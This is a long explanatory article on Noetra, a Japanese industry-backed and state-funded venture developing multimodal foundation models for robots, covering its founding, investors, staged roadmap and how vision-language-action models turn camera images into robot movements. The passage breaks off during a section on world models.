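# Japan AI Foundation Model Development (Noetra) and its plan for an AI model to run robots and industrial machines

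## The company announced in April 2026 and what it has become

Noetra is a Tokyo company that develops an AI model for robots and industrial machines. Four large Japanese companies lead it: the telecommunications operator SoftBank Corp., the computer and communications equipment maker NEC, the carmaker Honda, and Sony. Forty other companies and organisations own shares, including steelmakers, banks, insurers and robot makers. The industry ministry, METI, funds the work through a five-year project named FRONTia. NEDO, the ministry's agency for funding industrial research, runs the contract, and AIST, a national research institute, leads the supporting research.

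Noetra first appeared by name in the press in April 2026, as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. It plans to train a large general model that Japanese companies can adapt to their own robot arms, vehicles and production lines.

### Foundation models and physical AI

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that make up most of it. Software gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The final values, called weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on their own computers. Noetra is to release its weights within Japan while the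 project is still running, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the plan.

Noetra's model will rarely go straight into a machine. Developers will usually fine-tune it first, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data for one use. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), a set of slides dated 13 April, has a diagram of the intended layers. Computing equipment is at the bottom, followed by the foundation model, which Noetra supplies. Above that are models for a single industry, trained on that industry's data, then models for a single company, trained on the company's own records, and finally the applications that workers use. A steelmaker that wants AI to run a furnace would get a general model from Noetra, and somebody would still have to train it on furnace data.

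The model also has to be multimodal, meaning able to handle several kinds of data. In *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, a SoftBank investor page, Hironobu Tamba lists text, audio, images, video and sensor information as examples. Tamba, now president of Noetra, ran SoftBank's language-model subsidiary at the time. METI's slides also include measurements of physical properties such as wear and heat, which are scarce on the web.

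Physical AI is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through robots, vehicles or machines. In *「フィジカル領域の生成AI基盤モデルに関する研究開発」プロジェクトの概要*, an AIST presentation, Satoh (佐藤) contrasts it with earlier systems, whose inputs and outputs stayed mostly inside computers. Those systems took in web pages, documents and images and produced answers, summaries and translations. In *Investment in Noetra Corp* (2026), the robot maker FANUC describes physical AI as AI that can follow human instructions, perceive its surroundings and decide for itself.

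A conventional industrial robot only repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, either by guiding the arm through a series of positions or by typing them in. The controller stores the positions, and the arm repeats them all day, quickly and very precisely. This works only if every part is where the program expects it. If a bracket arrives three centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it, so factories install fixtures and feeders that put every part in the same place. Some robots use a camera to measure how far a part is out of place and shift the path by that amount, but an engineer still has to program the path.

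A robot controlled by a physical AI model doesn't need a stored path. The controller sends the model the current camera image and an instruction, such as "put the brackets in the tray". The model computes a short movement, the arm carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new image. If a bracket is displaced, the image changes, and so the model computes a different movement. However, nobody can read the robot's next movement from a program beforehand, so a factory needs other grounds for trusting the robot.

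### The reports of 12 April

The April news came from the press, not the companies. Jiji Press and Nikkei Asia both reported on Sunday, 12 April, that the new company existed, but their accounts cover different details.

Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported, citing unnamed sources, that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had each taken more than 10% of the company and that several other firms were negotiating for smaller stakes. Jiji also reported that engineers from SoftBank and from Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo AI company, would probably take part, and that the company would apply to NEDO for funding. The article described high-performance AI for broad use by Japanese companies, but did not mention robots or give a model size.

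The plan to run robots and most of the figures were reported by Nikkei. DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China* lists the details from Nikkei's report: about 100 engineers, a model of about one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, and widespread use by fiscal 2030 (April 2030 to March 2031). SoftBank and NEC would lead development, while manufacturers such as Honda would contribute their factory knowledge. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*, also based on Nikkei's reporting, lists eight investors in what it calls a new SoftBank unit: NEC, Honda, Sony, Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and three large banks. According to the same article, all data processing would take place in Japan, partly in a data centre that SoftBank is building in a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese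 tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), citing Nikkei, adds that Honda would be the first to use the model, in self-driving vehicles, and that Sony was interested in robotics and gaming hardware.

Other outlets then added material that readers could mistake for part of the plan. DIGITIMES Asia cites TechWire Asia, a trade publication, for a forecast that Japan will be short of 11 million workers by 2040 and a projection of the Japanese physical AI market for 2035. Both support the case for such a venture but give no information about this one. SiliconANGLE named SoftBank Group Corp. as the partner and contrasted the venture with the billions that company has put into OpenAI, but the shareholder is SoftBank Corp., the group's telecommunications subsidiary.

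The ownership figure of "more than 10%" is only a minimum. It is consistent with either four equal partners or a SoftBank subsidiary with three sizeable minority owners, as The Decoder's phrase "Softbank unit" suggests.

The plan was public before April. On 21 December 2025, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* reported that a company would start in the spring, with more than ten investors and with engineers from SoftBank and PFN. Malay Mail (2025) published a fuller version the same day, including the hundred experts and the trillion parameters. It cited a Russian news agency, which cited the newspaper Yomiuri, which cited a draft plan.

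The goal of a one-trillion-parameter model was SoftBank's before it was a national one. In the investor page quoted above, Tamba gave about one trillion parameters as the medium- to long-term aim of SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary he headed, when its target for the end of fiscal 2024 was 390 billion. The companies gave no parameter count when they launched the work in July, and NEDO's summary of the project contains none, so neither commits Noetra to the trillion reported in the press. The omission matters little, because a parameter count indicates how much memory and computing a model needs but is a poor guide to whether it can steer a robot arm.

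### Founding, selection and a new name

Sources differ on when Noetra was founded. IntelliNews' *Japanese groups weigh backing SoftBank-led AI venture* (2026), following Jiji, reports that the four companies established the venture in April. Mitsubishi Electric's *国産汎用 AI 基盤モデルの研究開発を行う Noetra へ出資* (2026), a notice of its own investment, includes a short company profile that gives the founding date as January 2026. The profile is better evidence because an investor would take such details from the company itself. Both dates could be right if SoftBank registered the company in January and the partners bought in during the spring, though that sequence is a guess.

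The April timing had a practical reason, as the news broke ten days before NEDO's deadline for proposals, which it accepted from 24 March until noon on 22 April. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), the call for proposals, partly explains the venture's structure. Each proposal had to cover both a development track, which builds and supplies the models, and an exploratory track, which does supporting research with institutes in Japan and abroad. The assessors were to consider whether the staff had built foundation models from scratch, whether good developers could join regardless of their current employer, and whether many other companies would build specialised models on top. A single electronics company would have struggled to meet all these requirements, but a jointly owned company with borrowed engineers and a national institute as its partner fits them closely.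 The fit is unsurprising, since Jiji had named the planned company as a likely applicant three months before the call opened.

The company was still seeking shareholders in late May, when IntelliNews, citing Jiji, reported that Fujitsu and the chemicals maker Asahi Kasei were among several companies considering stakes of tens of millions of yen each. Fujitsu's chief executive, Takahito Tokita, said that day that he saw value in developing domestic models.

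An outside panel of six met on 3 June to judge the proposals. Its members, listed in NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧*, were Hitoshi Matsubara of Kyoto Tachibana University, who chaired it, two other university professors, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a McKinsey partner and an engineer from Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary. The Microsoft engineer's inclusion is a little surprising because the project is about independence from American AI.

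On 30 June NEDO published the result, selecting only one proposal, a joint submission from Noetra and AIST. Asia Times printed its title in English as "Research and Development of Physical AI Foundation Technologies for Real-World Native Applications". NEDO's list of selected organisations, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, puts the old company name in brackets after the new one, which confirms that Noetra is the company in the April reports. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced the decision after a cabinet meeting that day. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* put the aid at 387.3 billion yen and now described the model as the basis of a system that controls robots.

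### The launch and the 44 investors

Noetra and its four lead companies announced the start of full-scale research on 16 July, in a joint release that Honda published as *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. By then 44 companies and organisations had invested, including the four leaders, which the release lists among the participants. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (2026) mistakenly counted "a further 44" in addition to the four.

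According to the same article, the first model is due by fiscal 2027, more than a year away. But the joint release gives the date as the fiscal year ending in March 2027, which in Japan is fiscal 2026. Jiji had also reported that a first model could appear within the current fiscal year.

The release lists 42 participants. They include the steelmakers Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and JFE Steel; the robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries; the machine-tool builders DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak; and Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and most of the other large Japanese electronics companies. Three banks, three insurers and the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo have also joined, though their businesses are far from robotics. So have two AI developers that might have been rivals, PFN and Sakana AI. Honda is the only carmaker on the list, although Asia Times reports that Toyota's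 Frontier Research Center has begun joint research with PFN on physical AI.

Most of the 44 shareholders probably don't have much money at risk. If the later investors each paid under 100 million yen, as Jiji's sources described in May, forty of them contributed less than 4 billion yen in total, or about 1% of the public money for the first year. The four leaders presumably paid more. Most of the others seem to have invested to be close to the project, and any engineers and data they contribute will matter far more than their capital.

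### Who does what

Tamba, the president, comes from SoftBank's work on language models. Under him, SB Intuitions completed Sarashina, a 460-billion-parameter model, in fiscal 2024, according to SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. The Next Web writes that he left SoftBank to run Noetra, though Asia Times, three weeks earlier, still described him as a senior executive officer there. He told Reuters that the venture was a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI, according to The Next Web's summary of the interview.

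Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks (PFN), will lead model development at Noetra, according to the company's announcement, *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). PFN is also lending engineers from the team that built its language model, PLaMo, from scratch, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka. This is a change from the April reports, in which SoftBank and NEC were to lead development and PFN was to supply some of the staff. PFN has sold a mobile robot, Kachaka, and built control systems for oil refineries, which gives it experience that a pure language-model developer would lack.

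In the joint release, SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, described its contribution as AI infrastructure "and other resources". NEC offers its experience in building foundation models from scratch and wants to develop specialised models on top of Noetra's. Honda and Sony were vaguer about their plans in July than Nikkei had been in April. Honda's president, Toshihiro Mibe, spoke of using the results in fields including mobility and robotics, but did not mention self-driving cars or being first. Sony's Hiroki Totoki mentioned entertainment and semiconductors, whereas the April reports had mentioned robotics and gaming hardware.

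AIST runs the exploratory track, which has five research areas: basic principles and efficiency, vision and 3D, speech and audio, robots and digital twins (computer replicas of physical equipment), and agents. The two tracks share people, according to an account of a July workshop by GENIAC (2026), a METI programme that supports AI developers. Okanohara directs the first area, and Yoshihisa Ijiri, who works in Noetra's Development Strategy Office, directs the second. Although the project aims for national independence, two of the other three directors, Shinji Watanabe and Graham Neubig, are professors at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The call for proposals had asked for such foreign links, on the grounds that Japanese companies working alone might fall behind.

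Ijiri also presented a staffing plan at the workshop. It calls for about 100 engineers and researchers on the development track in fiscal 2026, which matches the hundred people mentioned in the December and April reports. Noetra intends to hire and train many of them before dividing them among four departments, for language models, omni-modal models (which combine text, images, video and sound), world models (which predict how a physical scene will change) and strategic research.

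## The models Noetra plans to build, stage by stage

Noetra plans to build language, omni-modal and world models in that order, with a department for each. It will start with a model that handles text, extend it to pictures and sound, and then try to make it represent physical space. The joint release that Honda published gives a date for each stage. In its call for proposals, NEDO divided the work into three development items, which correspond fairly closely to these stages.

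| Stage | Due | What goes in | What comes out | Closest NEDO item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Text | Text, including plans and commands for other software | 1: basic abilities |
| Omni-modal model | By fiscal 2028 | Text, images, video and sound | Text, and possibly images and sound | 2: multimodal abilities |
| Real-world native AI | Fiscal 2030 | The same, plus spatial and physical data | Descriptions, reconstructions and predictions of physical scenes | 3: extension to physical AI, and evaluation |

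The output column is partly guesswork, because Noetra has explained what its models should understand in more detail than what they should produce.

NEDO put physical properties under item 2, together with images, video and sound, whereas Noetra leaves them until fiscal 2030. Item 3 covers ways to extend the models to real-world tasks and ways to test them, rather than another model, and Noetra can hardly leave that work until the last year. NEDO also refused bids for single items, so Noetra and AIST have to deliver all three.

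### Fiscal 2026: a reasoning model strong in Japanese

The first model is a language model. Noetra wants it to understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions. It is also meant to serve as the core of AI agents, programs in which a model plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out. In the industry, "reasoning model" usually means a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers typically train this behaviour by giving the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and adjusting its parameters to favour the attempts that reached the right answer.

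A language model is a useful start for a robot project even without camera input. A robot told to "clear the bench and put anything sharp in the red box" has to work out which objects count as sharp and what to move first, and a language model has learned a good deal about both from text. The later stages can also build on this model, since adding image input to it costs much less than starting again. Okanohara, the head of model development, expects physical AI in particular to need more advanced reasoning training in the long term, according to the workshop account by GENIAC (2026).

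Reasoning models that are good at Japanese already exist. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes a family of them, released in February with up to 32 billion parameters. The versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters had the best results on Japanese tasks among open models of similar or smaller size. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. The institute developed them with AIST, Noetra's partner in FRONTia, by further training Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

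So a Japanese factory could have had such a model before NEDO selected Noetra. But Japanese engineers did not train Qwen3 Swallow from scratch. Noetra's research partner adapted it from a Chinese model. That matters to NEDO, which worries about specialised Japanese models being built on foreign ones. To win customers who care only about performance, Noetra's first model has to outperform Qwen3 Swallow.

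### Fiscal 2028: images, video and sound

The omni-modal model adds the ability to process images and sound. In a typical design, software cuts an image into small patches and converts each patch into the same kind of list of numbers that the model uses for words. It does the same with short slices of sound. One network can then process text, images and sound together, and it learns which sights and sounds go with which words by training on pictures and recordings with matching text. A maintenance worker could film a rattling pump and ask what is wrong with it, and the model would use the picture, the noise and the question together.

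It is unclear whether this model will also produce pictures and sound. The joint release mentions only "seamlessly processing" the four kinds of data, and NEDO's project summary describes a model that understands images, video and sound but does not mention generating them.

The schedule for this stage is tight. Noetra is starting on computers run by other Japan-based operators, and its own much larger computing centre is due to open in June 2028. Fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029, which leaves about ten months for training, testing and release if Noetra wants to use the new machines. If construction ran half a year late, Noetra would have to delay the model or build a smaller one. NEDO's initial contract also runs out in March 2028, before the omni-modal model is due, so this stage depends on a renewal.

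### Fiscal 2030: real-world native AI

Noetra commits less firmly to the later stages. In the joint release, it "aims to build" the reasoning model and "plans to develop" the omni-modal one, but for fiscal 2030 it will only "pursue the realization of" real-world native AI. NEDO is more cautious still, writing in its summary that the project aims to contribute to such AI. This caution is sensible because nobody has settled what would count as achieving real-world native AI.

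According to the summary, the model should handle space and physical properties well enough to recognise, reproduce and predict the real world. Suppose a camera is pointed at a stack of steel pipes. To recognise the scene, the model has to work out how far away each pipe is and which pipes rest on which. To reproduce it, the model has to generate a matching scene, which an engineer could use to test a robot's movements in simulation. Prediction is hardest, because the model has to compute what will happen to the stack if a gripper pulls out the lowest pipe. NEDO calls the model from this stage a world foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose world model.

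The fiscal 2030 model would add physical data to the kinds used for the omni-modal model. A video can show a box sliding across a floor, but not how heavy the box is or how rough the floor is. Toshikazu Okuya, a senior METI official, told the July workshop that the ministry plans to commission datasets on friction and touch through its GENIAC programme. If those datasets are small or too specialised, the fiscal 2030 model may be only an improved version of the omni-modal model.

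### The reasoning line and the generative line

At the workshop, Okanohara described the same plan differently, saying Noetra would develop a "reasoning foundation model" and a "generative foundation model" while working on larger scale, on combining kinds of data and on world models. A language model that reasons also generates text, so by "generative" he presumably meant models that produce images and video. His colleague Yoshihisa Ijiri said that research on image generation would begin alongside the work on speech, vision and language, with the ultimate goal of a world model that can understand and generate the physical world.

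On this reading, a model from the reasoning line, shown a cup near the edge of a table, predicts in words that the cup will fall if someone pushes it. A model from the generative line produces a video of the fall. The video is useful to a robot because it includes details the sentence leaves out, such as where and when the cup lands. But the video can look convincing and still be wrong. The cup may fall a little too slowly or pass through the corner of the table, and a robot that used the video to plan a catch would miss.

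Presumably, the language-model and omni-modal departments would develop the reasoning models, the world-model department would develop the generative models, and the strategic research department would work on longer-term research. In fiscal 2026 this is mostly still a plan, because hiring comes first. None of the four departments focuses on robot control.

### A base for other companies' models

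NEDO's call describes a multimodal model that serves as a base on which companies develop their own physical AI models, along with smaller and more efficient ones. The system that controls the robots is separate, and somebody other than Noetra will usually build it. According to the April press reports, Noetra itself would build a model that controls robots and machines. Jiji Press came closer to NEDO's description on 30 June, when it referred to the basis of a system that controls robots.

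A model that controls a robot arm has to output movements, such as changes in joint angles and grip force, many times a second. Nothing in Noetra's published roadmap outputs movements. Ijiri's list for the development track includes agent capabilities, physical reasoning, advanced knowledge and safety features, but no robot actions. In GENIAC's account, the only planned model that would turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is part of AIST's research.

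Some statements suggest otherwise. Okanohara said the project's objective is AI that can understand the real world "and take concrete action". Preferred Networks includes control among the functions of physical AI. After the launch event in Tokyo, 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, described the goal as a "brain" for factory automation, cooperating robots and self-driving vehicles. These statements are compatible with NEDO's version if they refer to finished products, to which other companies add the last layer. NEDO's call is also the better evidence, because it sets the terms of the state-funded work.

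A robot maker that wanted to use Noetra's model would therefore have to take the weights, add a component that converts the model's internal results into movements of its own arm, record the arm doing the job many times, train the combined system on the recordings and then test it. Noetra could deliver all its models on time before any robot had used them. People could also blame a good base model for robots that failed because their makers had too few recordings.

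Asia Times writes that Noetra doesn't aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-use models. This is a fair description of its business, but the technology overlaps. Those developers also make models with broad knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and customers will compare Noetra's models with theirs during the first two stages.

### What AIST's research is meant to add

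The exploratory track covers problems that Noetra's roadmap doesn't solve by itself. 台灣產經新聞網 counted 13 research institutions in it, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo. They work in five areas.

On principles and efficiency, Okanohara wants to find out how models work internally and how they can learn from limited data, transfer knowledge between fields and keep learning over a long period. Continual learning would be useful in a factory because products, tools and materials change while a finished model's weights stay fixed. Training the model further on new data can weaken its existing abilities.

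Ijiri's area, vision and 3D, is closest to Noetra's plan. Its goal is to generate physically consistent images and video from language, which addresses the problem of the cup that falls too slowly. It also includes models of how people handle objects, and research on agents with bodies.

Shinji Watanabe's speech and audio group covers speech, ambient sound, music and signals from the human body. Ambient sound matters most for industry, because experienced workers often hear that a machine is wearing out before they can see it.

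Yukiyasu Domae of AIST directs the work on robots and digital twins, and his group plans the VLA model. He wants people and robots to work together while sharing language, vision and behaviour. One of his themes is cross-embodiment learning, in which a single model learns from robots with different bodies, so that recordings from one type of arm help to train another. This could matter a great deal to Noetra's shareholders, because their robots differ and each shareholder has only its own recordings. His other themes are understanding and working with people, and adapting to changing surroundings.

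The agents group, led by Graham Neubig, will study how large numbers of agents cooperate, context from a first-person viewpoint, the modelling of real and virtual worlds, and users' unstated needs. It also plans to share simulation environments and evaluation methods. These may be the track's most immediately useful products, because Noetra needs places to train and test its models well before 2030.

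The main way for this work to get into Noetra's models is through people who work on both tracks, such as Okanohara and Ijiri. NEDO also required both tracks to work on every development item, and METI's Takuya Watanabe promised flexible management and close cooperation between them. GENIAC's account gives no procedure or dates beyond that. Timing could be difficult because developers have to fix a large model's basic design before a long training run, so a discovery made halfway through usually has to wait for the next model. With three main models in five years, Noetra will have few chances to make deep changes. New training data, tests and fine-tuning methods are easier to add late.

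### Size and benchmarks

NEDO's description of the work sets no minimum model size, so the trillion parameters in press reports are only an ambition. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, as is common, takes up about two terabytes of memory. That is far too much for the computer inside a robot, so it would have to run in a data centre.

The model could also be useful outside factories, for training smaller models. In an interview SoftBank published, Tamba explained how he used this method, called distillation, at the company. Engineers first build a very large "teacher" model, which is slow and expensive to run. They use it to generate training data for a smaller "student" model, which customers receive. This fits NEDO's wish for a base from which others can develop efficient models. Tamba also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used AI-written questions and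 answers for part of its training. He thinks this works only if the teacher is strong, and that building a strong teacher still requires a large investment in computing.

PFN's experience suggests that size matters less than that. According to NEDO's *世界最大規模の高品質データセットの構築およびそれを用いた大規模言語モデルの開発*, a summary of a fiscal 2025 project, PFN set out to match models up to ten times larger by having a language model produce better training data. Its engineers saved computing by using a small model's weights as the starting values for a larger one with 31 billion parameters. They then removed the less useful parts of the larger model to get back to 8 billion parameters, and retrained the result with the larger model as its teacher. Okanohara has a background in this approach and now directs the modelling work, so a first model well below a trillion parameters wouldn't be surprising or mean that the project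 had failed.

NEDO has promised a procedure for evaluating performance, but not a public score. For now, it expects to use well-known benchmarks for general knowledge, logical reasoning and reasoning about several kinds of data. It acknowledges that there is no established measure of multimodal ability, so committees of outside experts and a METI governing board will review the measures together every year to keep them in line with internationally accepted ones.

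Annual revision is hard to avoid, because models now reach top scores on benchmarks so quickly that a target fixed in 2026 would mean little by 2030. But a project whose targets change every year can always look roughly on course. Publishing the targets in advance would help. NEDO asked applicants for numerical goals but left them out of its summary of the winning plan, so outsiders have no targets by which to judge the first model. None of the benchmarks that NEDO mentions involves a robot, so robot tests would have to come from item 3.

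### What the partners had already built

Noetra's partners have already built models of their own. The largest completed one is the 460-billion-parameter Sarashina from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, which distilled it into the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini. SoftBank employees tested the smaller model before its planned launch in autumn 2025. They were used to ChatGPT and Gemini, and Tamba admits that their first feedback was tough. The developers then changed the model almost weekly, and he says satisfaction rose steadily. He also planned to reach a trillion parameters by combining several 70-billion-parameter models with different specialities and continuing to train them as one, which would take about fourteen models.

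PFN's work is closer to what Noetra needs. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, its subsidiary Preferred Elements used public funding to develop a 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and speech, according to a results sheet from NEDO. The engineers trained the language model first, taught it to follow instructions, then added images and later speech. Noetra plans to follow the same sequence on a larger scale. The engineers also tested the initial training of a one-trillion-parameter language model, but the sheet doesn't report a finished model.

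The same sheet has the clearest score for any of the partners' models. On Jaster, a set of Japanese language tests, PFN's model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B, both with no worked examples in the prompt and with four. The tests covered six categories, including reading comprehension, question answering and mathematical reasoning. This was a real achievement for a team with far less money than its rivals, but the models it beat are now several generations old, and a Japanese text test doesn't show whether a model can judge the weight of a casting.

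On 22 June 2026, PFN released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, a Japanese-optimised model for companies, at less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and others, according to Asia Times. It has also published a translation model with open weights, which is listed in the company's blog index, Preferred Networks' *foundation model*. NEC has also built its own models, but the joint release does not include their sizes or scores.

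These companies have shown that they can train large models, but they have had more trouble getting people to use them. According to The Next Web, Japan's earlier national chatbots attracted few users at home or abroad. One Japanese developer's experience is consistent with this. The developer learned only from the Nikkei report in April that the investing companies had released their own language models, and wrote a blog post called *Japanese LLMs are Publicly Available. Why Does Nobody Know About Them?* Noetra has an advantage in finding users, since its 44 shareholders include many of the companies that might use its models.

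### Where development stood in December 2026

As far as public reports show, Noetra had not released a model or announced a schedule change or any prominent new hires by early December 2026. The most detailed account of its work is still GENIAC's report on the July workshop, which describes plans but gives no results.

The project could still be on schedule despite the silence, since NEDO expected to sign the contract only at the end of August and fiscal 2026 lasts until 31 March 2027. But seven months is a short time to assemble about a hundred engineers from different companies, prepare the data and train a competitive model on computers that other companies operate. The first release will therefore probably be modest in size or rely heavily on methods and data from PLaMo and Sarashina. The phrase "in phases" in the joint announcement would also allow Noetra to publish an early version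 by March and a stronger one later.

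## How a foundation model can control a robot or a machine

Noetra's planned models will output text and possibly images, but a robot arm needs a stream of numbers to control its motors. Engineers usually generate these numbers with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which learns from recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. Noetra has not announced a VLA model, so a robot maker that uses Noetra's weights will have to choose among the techniques that other developers have published.

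### From camera image to movement

A VLA model takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position. The images and words enter as lists of numbers, as they would in any multimodal model. The position is already a set of numbers, so a small extra layer is enough to convert it to the format that the network uses. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), which describes a model for two-armed robots, defines the task as learning the probability

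$$p(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = (I_t, \ell, s_t), \qquad A_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, and $s_t$ for the robot's position. The output $A_t$ is a sequence of $H$ future movements, which engineers call an action chunk.

Each movement $a$ is a short list of numbers. Tencent's model uses ten for each arm: three for the position of the hand, six for its orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. It measures positions from where the hand was at the start of the chunk. Ordinary geometry software works out which joint angles will bring a particular arm to that position, so the same output can work for arms of different shapes. Other developers leave the format open. The model in *Rho* (2026) accepts up to 32 numbers, which can be joint angles or hand positions, for one arm or several. The format matters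 to Noetra's shareholders because FANUC and Yaskawa could hardly pool their recordings if each robot's data used its own joint angles.

In *フィジカルAIに関する取組みとVLAの評価* (2026), a talk on AIST's robot research, Ryo Hanai (花井) showed the VLA model passing these numbers to an ordinary robot controller, which turns them into commands for the motors. The controller can also enforce limits that apply to every task, such as a maximum torque at each joint. A robot maker could therefore keep the controller it has refined for decades and replace only the stored path.

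Models produce movements in chunks because one pass through a large network takes longer than one step of the controller. As *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains, a chunk spreads the computing time for that pass over many steps. A model might compute 16 movements, let the arm carry out eight, and then start again with a new image. At 50 steps a second, eight movements last 160 milliseconds. If the bracket slips during that time, the arm keeps moving towards where the bracket was. Longer chunks give the model more time to compute but make the robot slower to react.

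### Movements as tokens

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers can make it output movements by adding tokens that stand for them. In the simplest version, they divide the range of each number that describes a movement into bins and give each bin a token. If a joint can turn between −10 and +10 degrees in one step, dividing that range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.08 degrees wide.

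The method uses many tokens. An arm that needs seven numbers per step uses 112 tokens for a chunk of 16 steps, and the model has to generate them in sequence. Karl Pertsch and colleagues introduced a more compact code in *FAST* (2025). Their software first uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each joint's path over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so few of the resulting numbers matter. The software rounds these numbers and then merges frequent combinations into single tokens, much as language models merge common letter sequences. In newer designs, which *ActionPiece* (2026) surveys, a second neural network learns the code from recorded movements.

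If $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the tokens for a chunk that a person demonstrated, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, o_t)$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the demonstrated movement, given the images, the instruction and the tokens before it. Developers train language models on text the same way, so they can reuse that software and mix robot recordings with ordinary text and pictures. Tencent's engineers object that rounding movements into tokens loses precision and that generating tokens one by one takes time. Compact codes reduce both problems but don't eliminate them.

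### Movements from random noise

The main alternative produces all the numbers in a chunk together, without rounding. It starts with random numbers and shifts them in a few steps until they form a usable movement. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a current version, which uses a method called flow matching. For training, they take a demonstrated chunk $A$, draw a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

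$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

For example, suppose a chunk has only one number. If the demonstrator moved the hand 4 millimetres and the random draw was −2, the direction to learn is 4 − (−2) = 6. Halfway along, at $\tau = 0.5$, the mixture is 1, and the network should output 6 when given that value at that point. When the trained robot is at work, it has no demonstration to aim for. The software draws a random number, again −2 in this example, uses the network to predict a direction, adds a quarter of it, and repeats, going through −0.5, 1 and 2.5 to 4. With real data, the predicted direction changes along the way because many demonstrations could fit the same noisy start. Yu and colleagues use four such steps, and Tencent uses ten.

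The random start lets the network learn more than one way to do a task. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around a post on the left and half on the right. A network trained only to minimise its average error would steer between the two paths and hit the post. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left path and others to the right. Diffusion, a closely related method, trains the network to predict the noise instead of the direction, so its loss is $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - \epsilon \rVert^2$.

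Yu and colleagues' experiment is the nearest published example of what a Japanese robot maker might do with Noetra's weights. They kept all the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model with 552 billion parameters, fixed and trained only an added network, the action head. It takes the numbers the large model computes internally and produces movements by flow matching. Because the large model didn't change, it had to process each recording only once. Robots using this model did better on average than robots using much smaller models, which is some support for building a large shared base model.

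An action head of this kind can't work through a chatbot's text interface, because it needs the numbers inside the model. This use therefore depends on NEDO's requirement that Noetra release its weights. But the experiment shows that a robot maker can already use an action head with a Chinese model.

Neither Noetra nor AIST has said publicly whether it prefers tokens or flow matching. According to GENIAC, AIST calls its planned model a "collaborative VLA", a name that describes the model's purpose more than its design. Hanai said his team at AIST concentrates on the later stages of training and gets its pre-trained models from partners. One of the partners he listed is a NEDO project for a domestic model, presumably FRONTia. If so, AIST may build its VLA on Noetra's model.

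### World models and what they are for

A VLA model computes a movement from a scene. A world model computes the next scene from the current one and a movement:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$$

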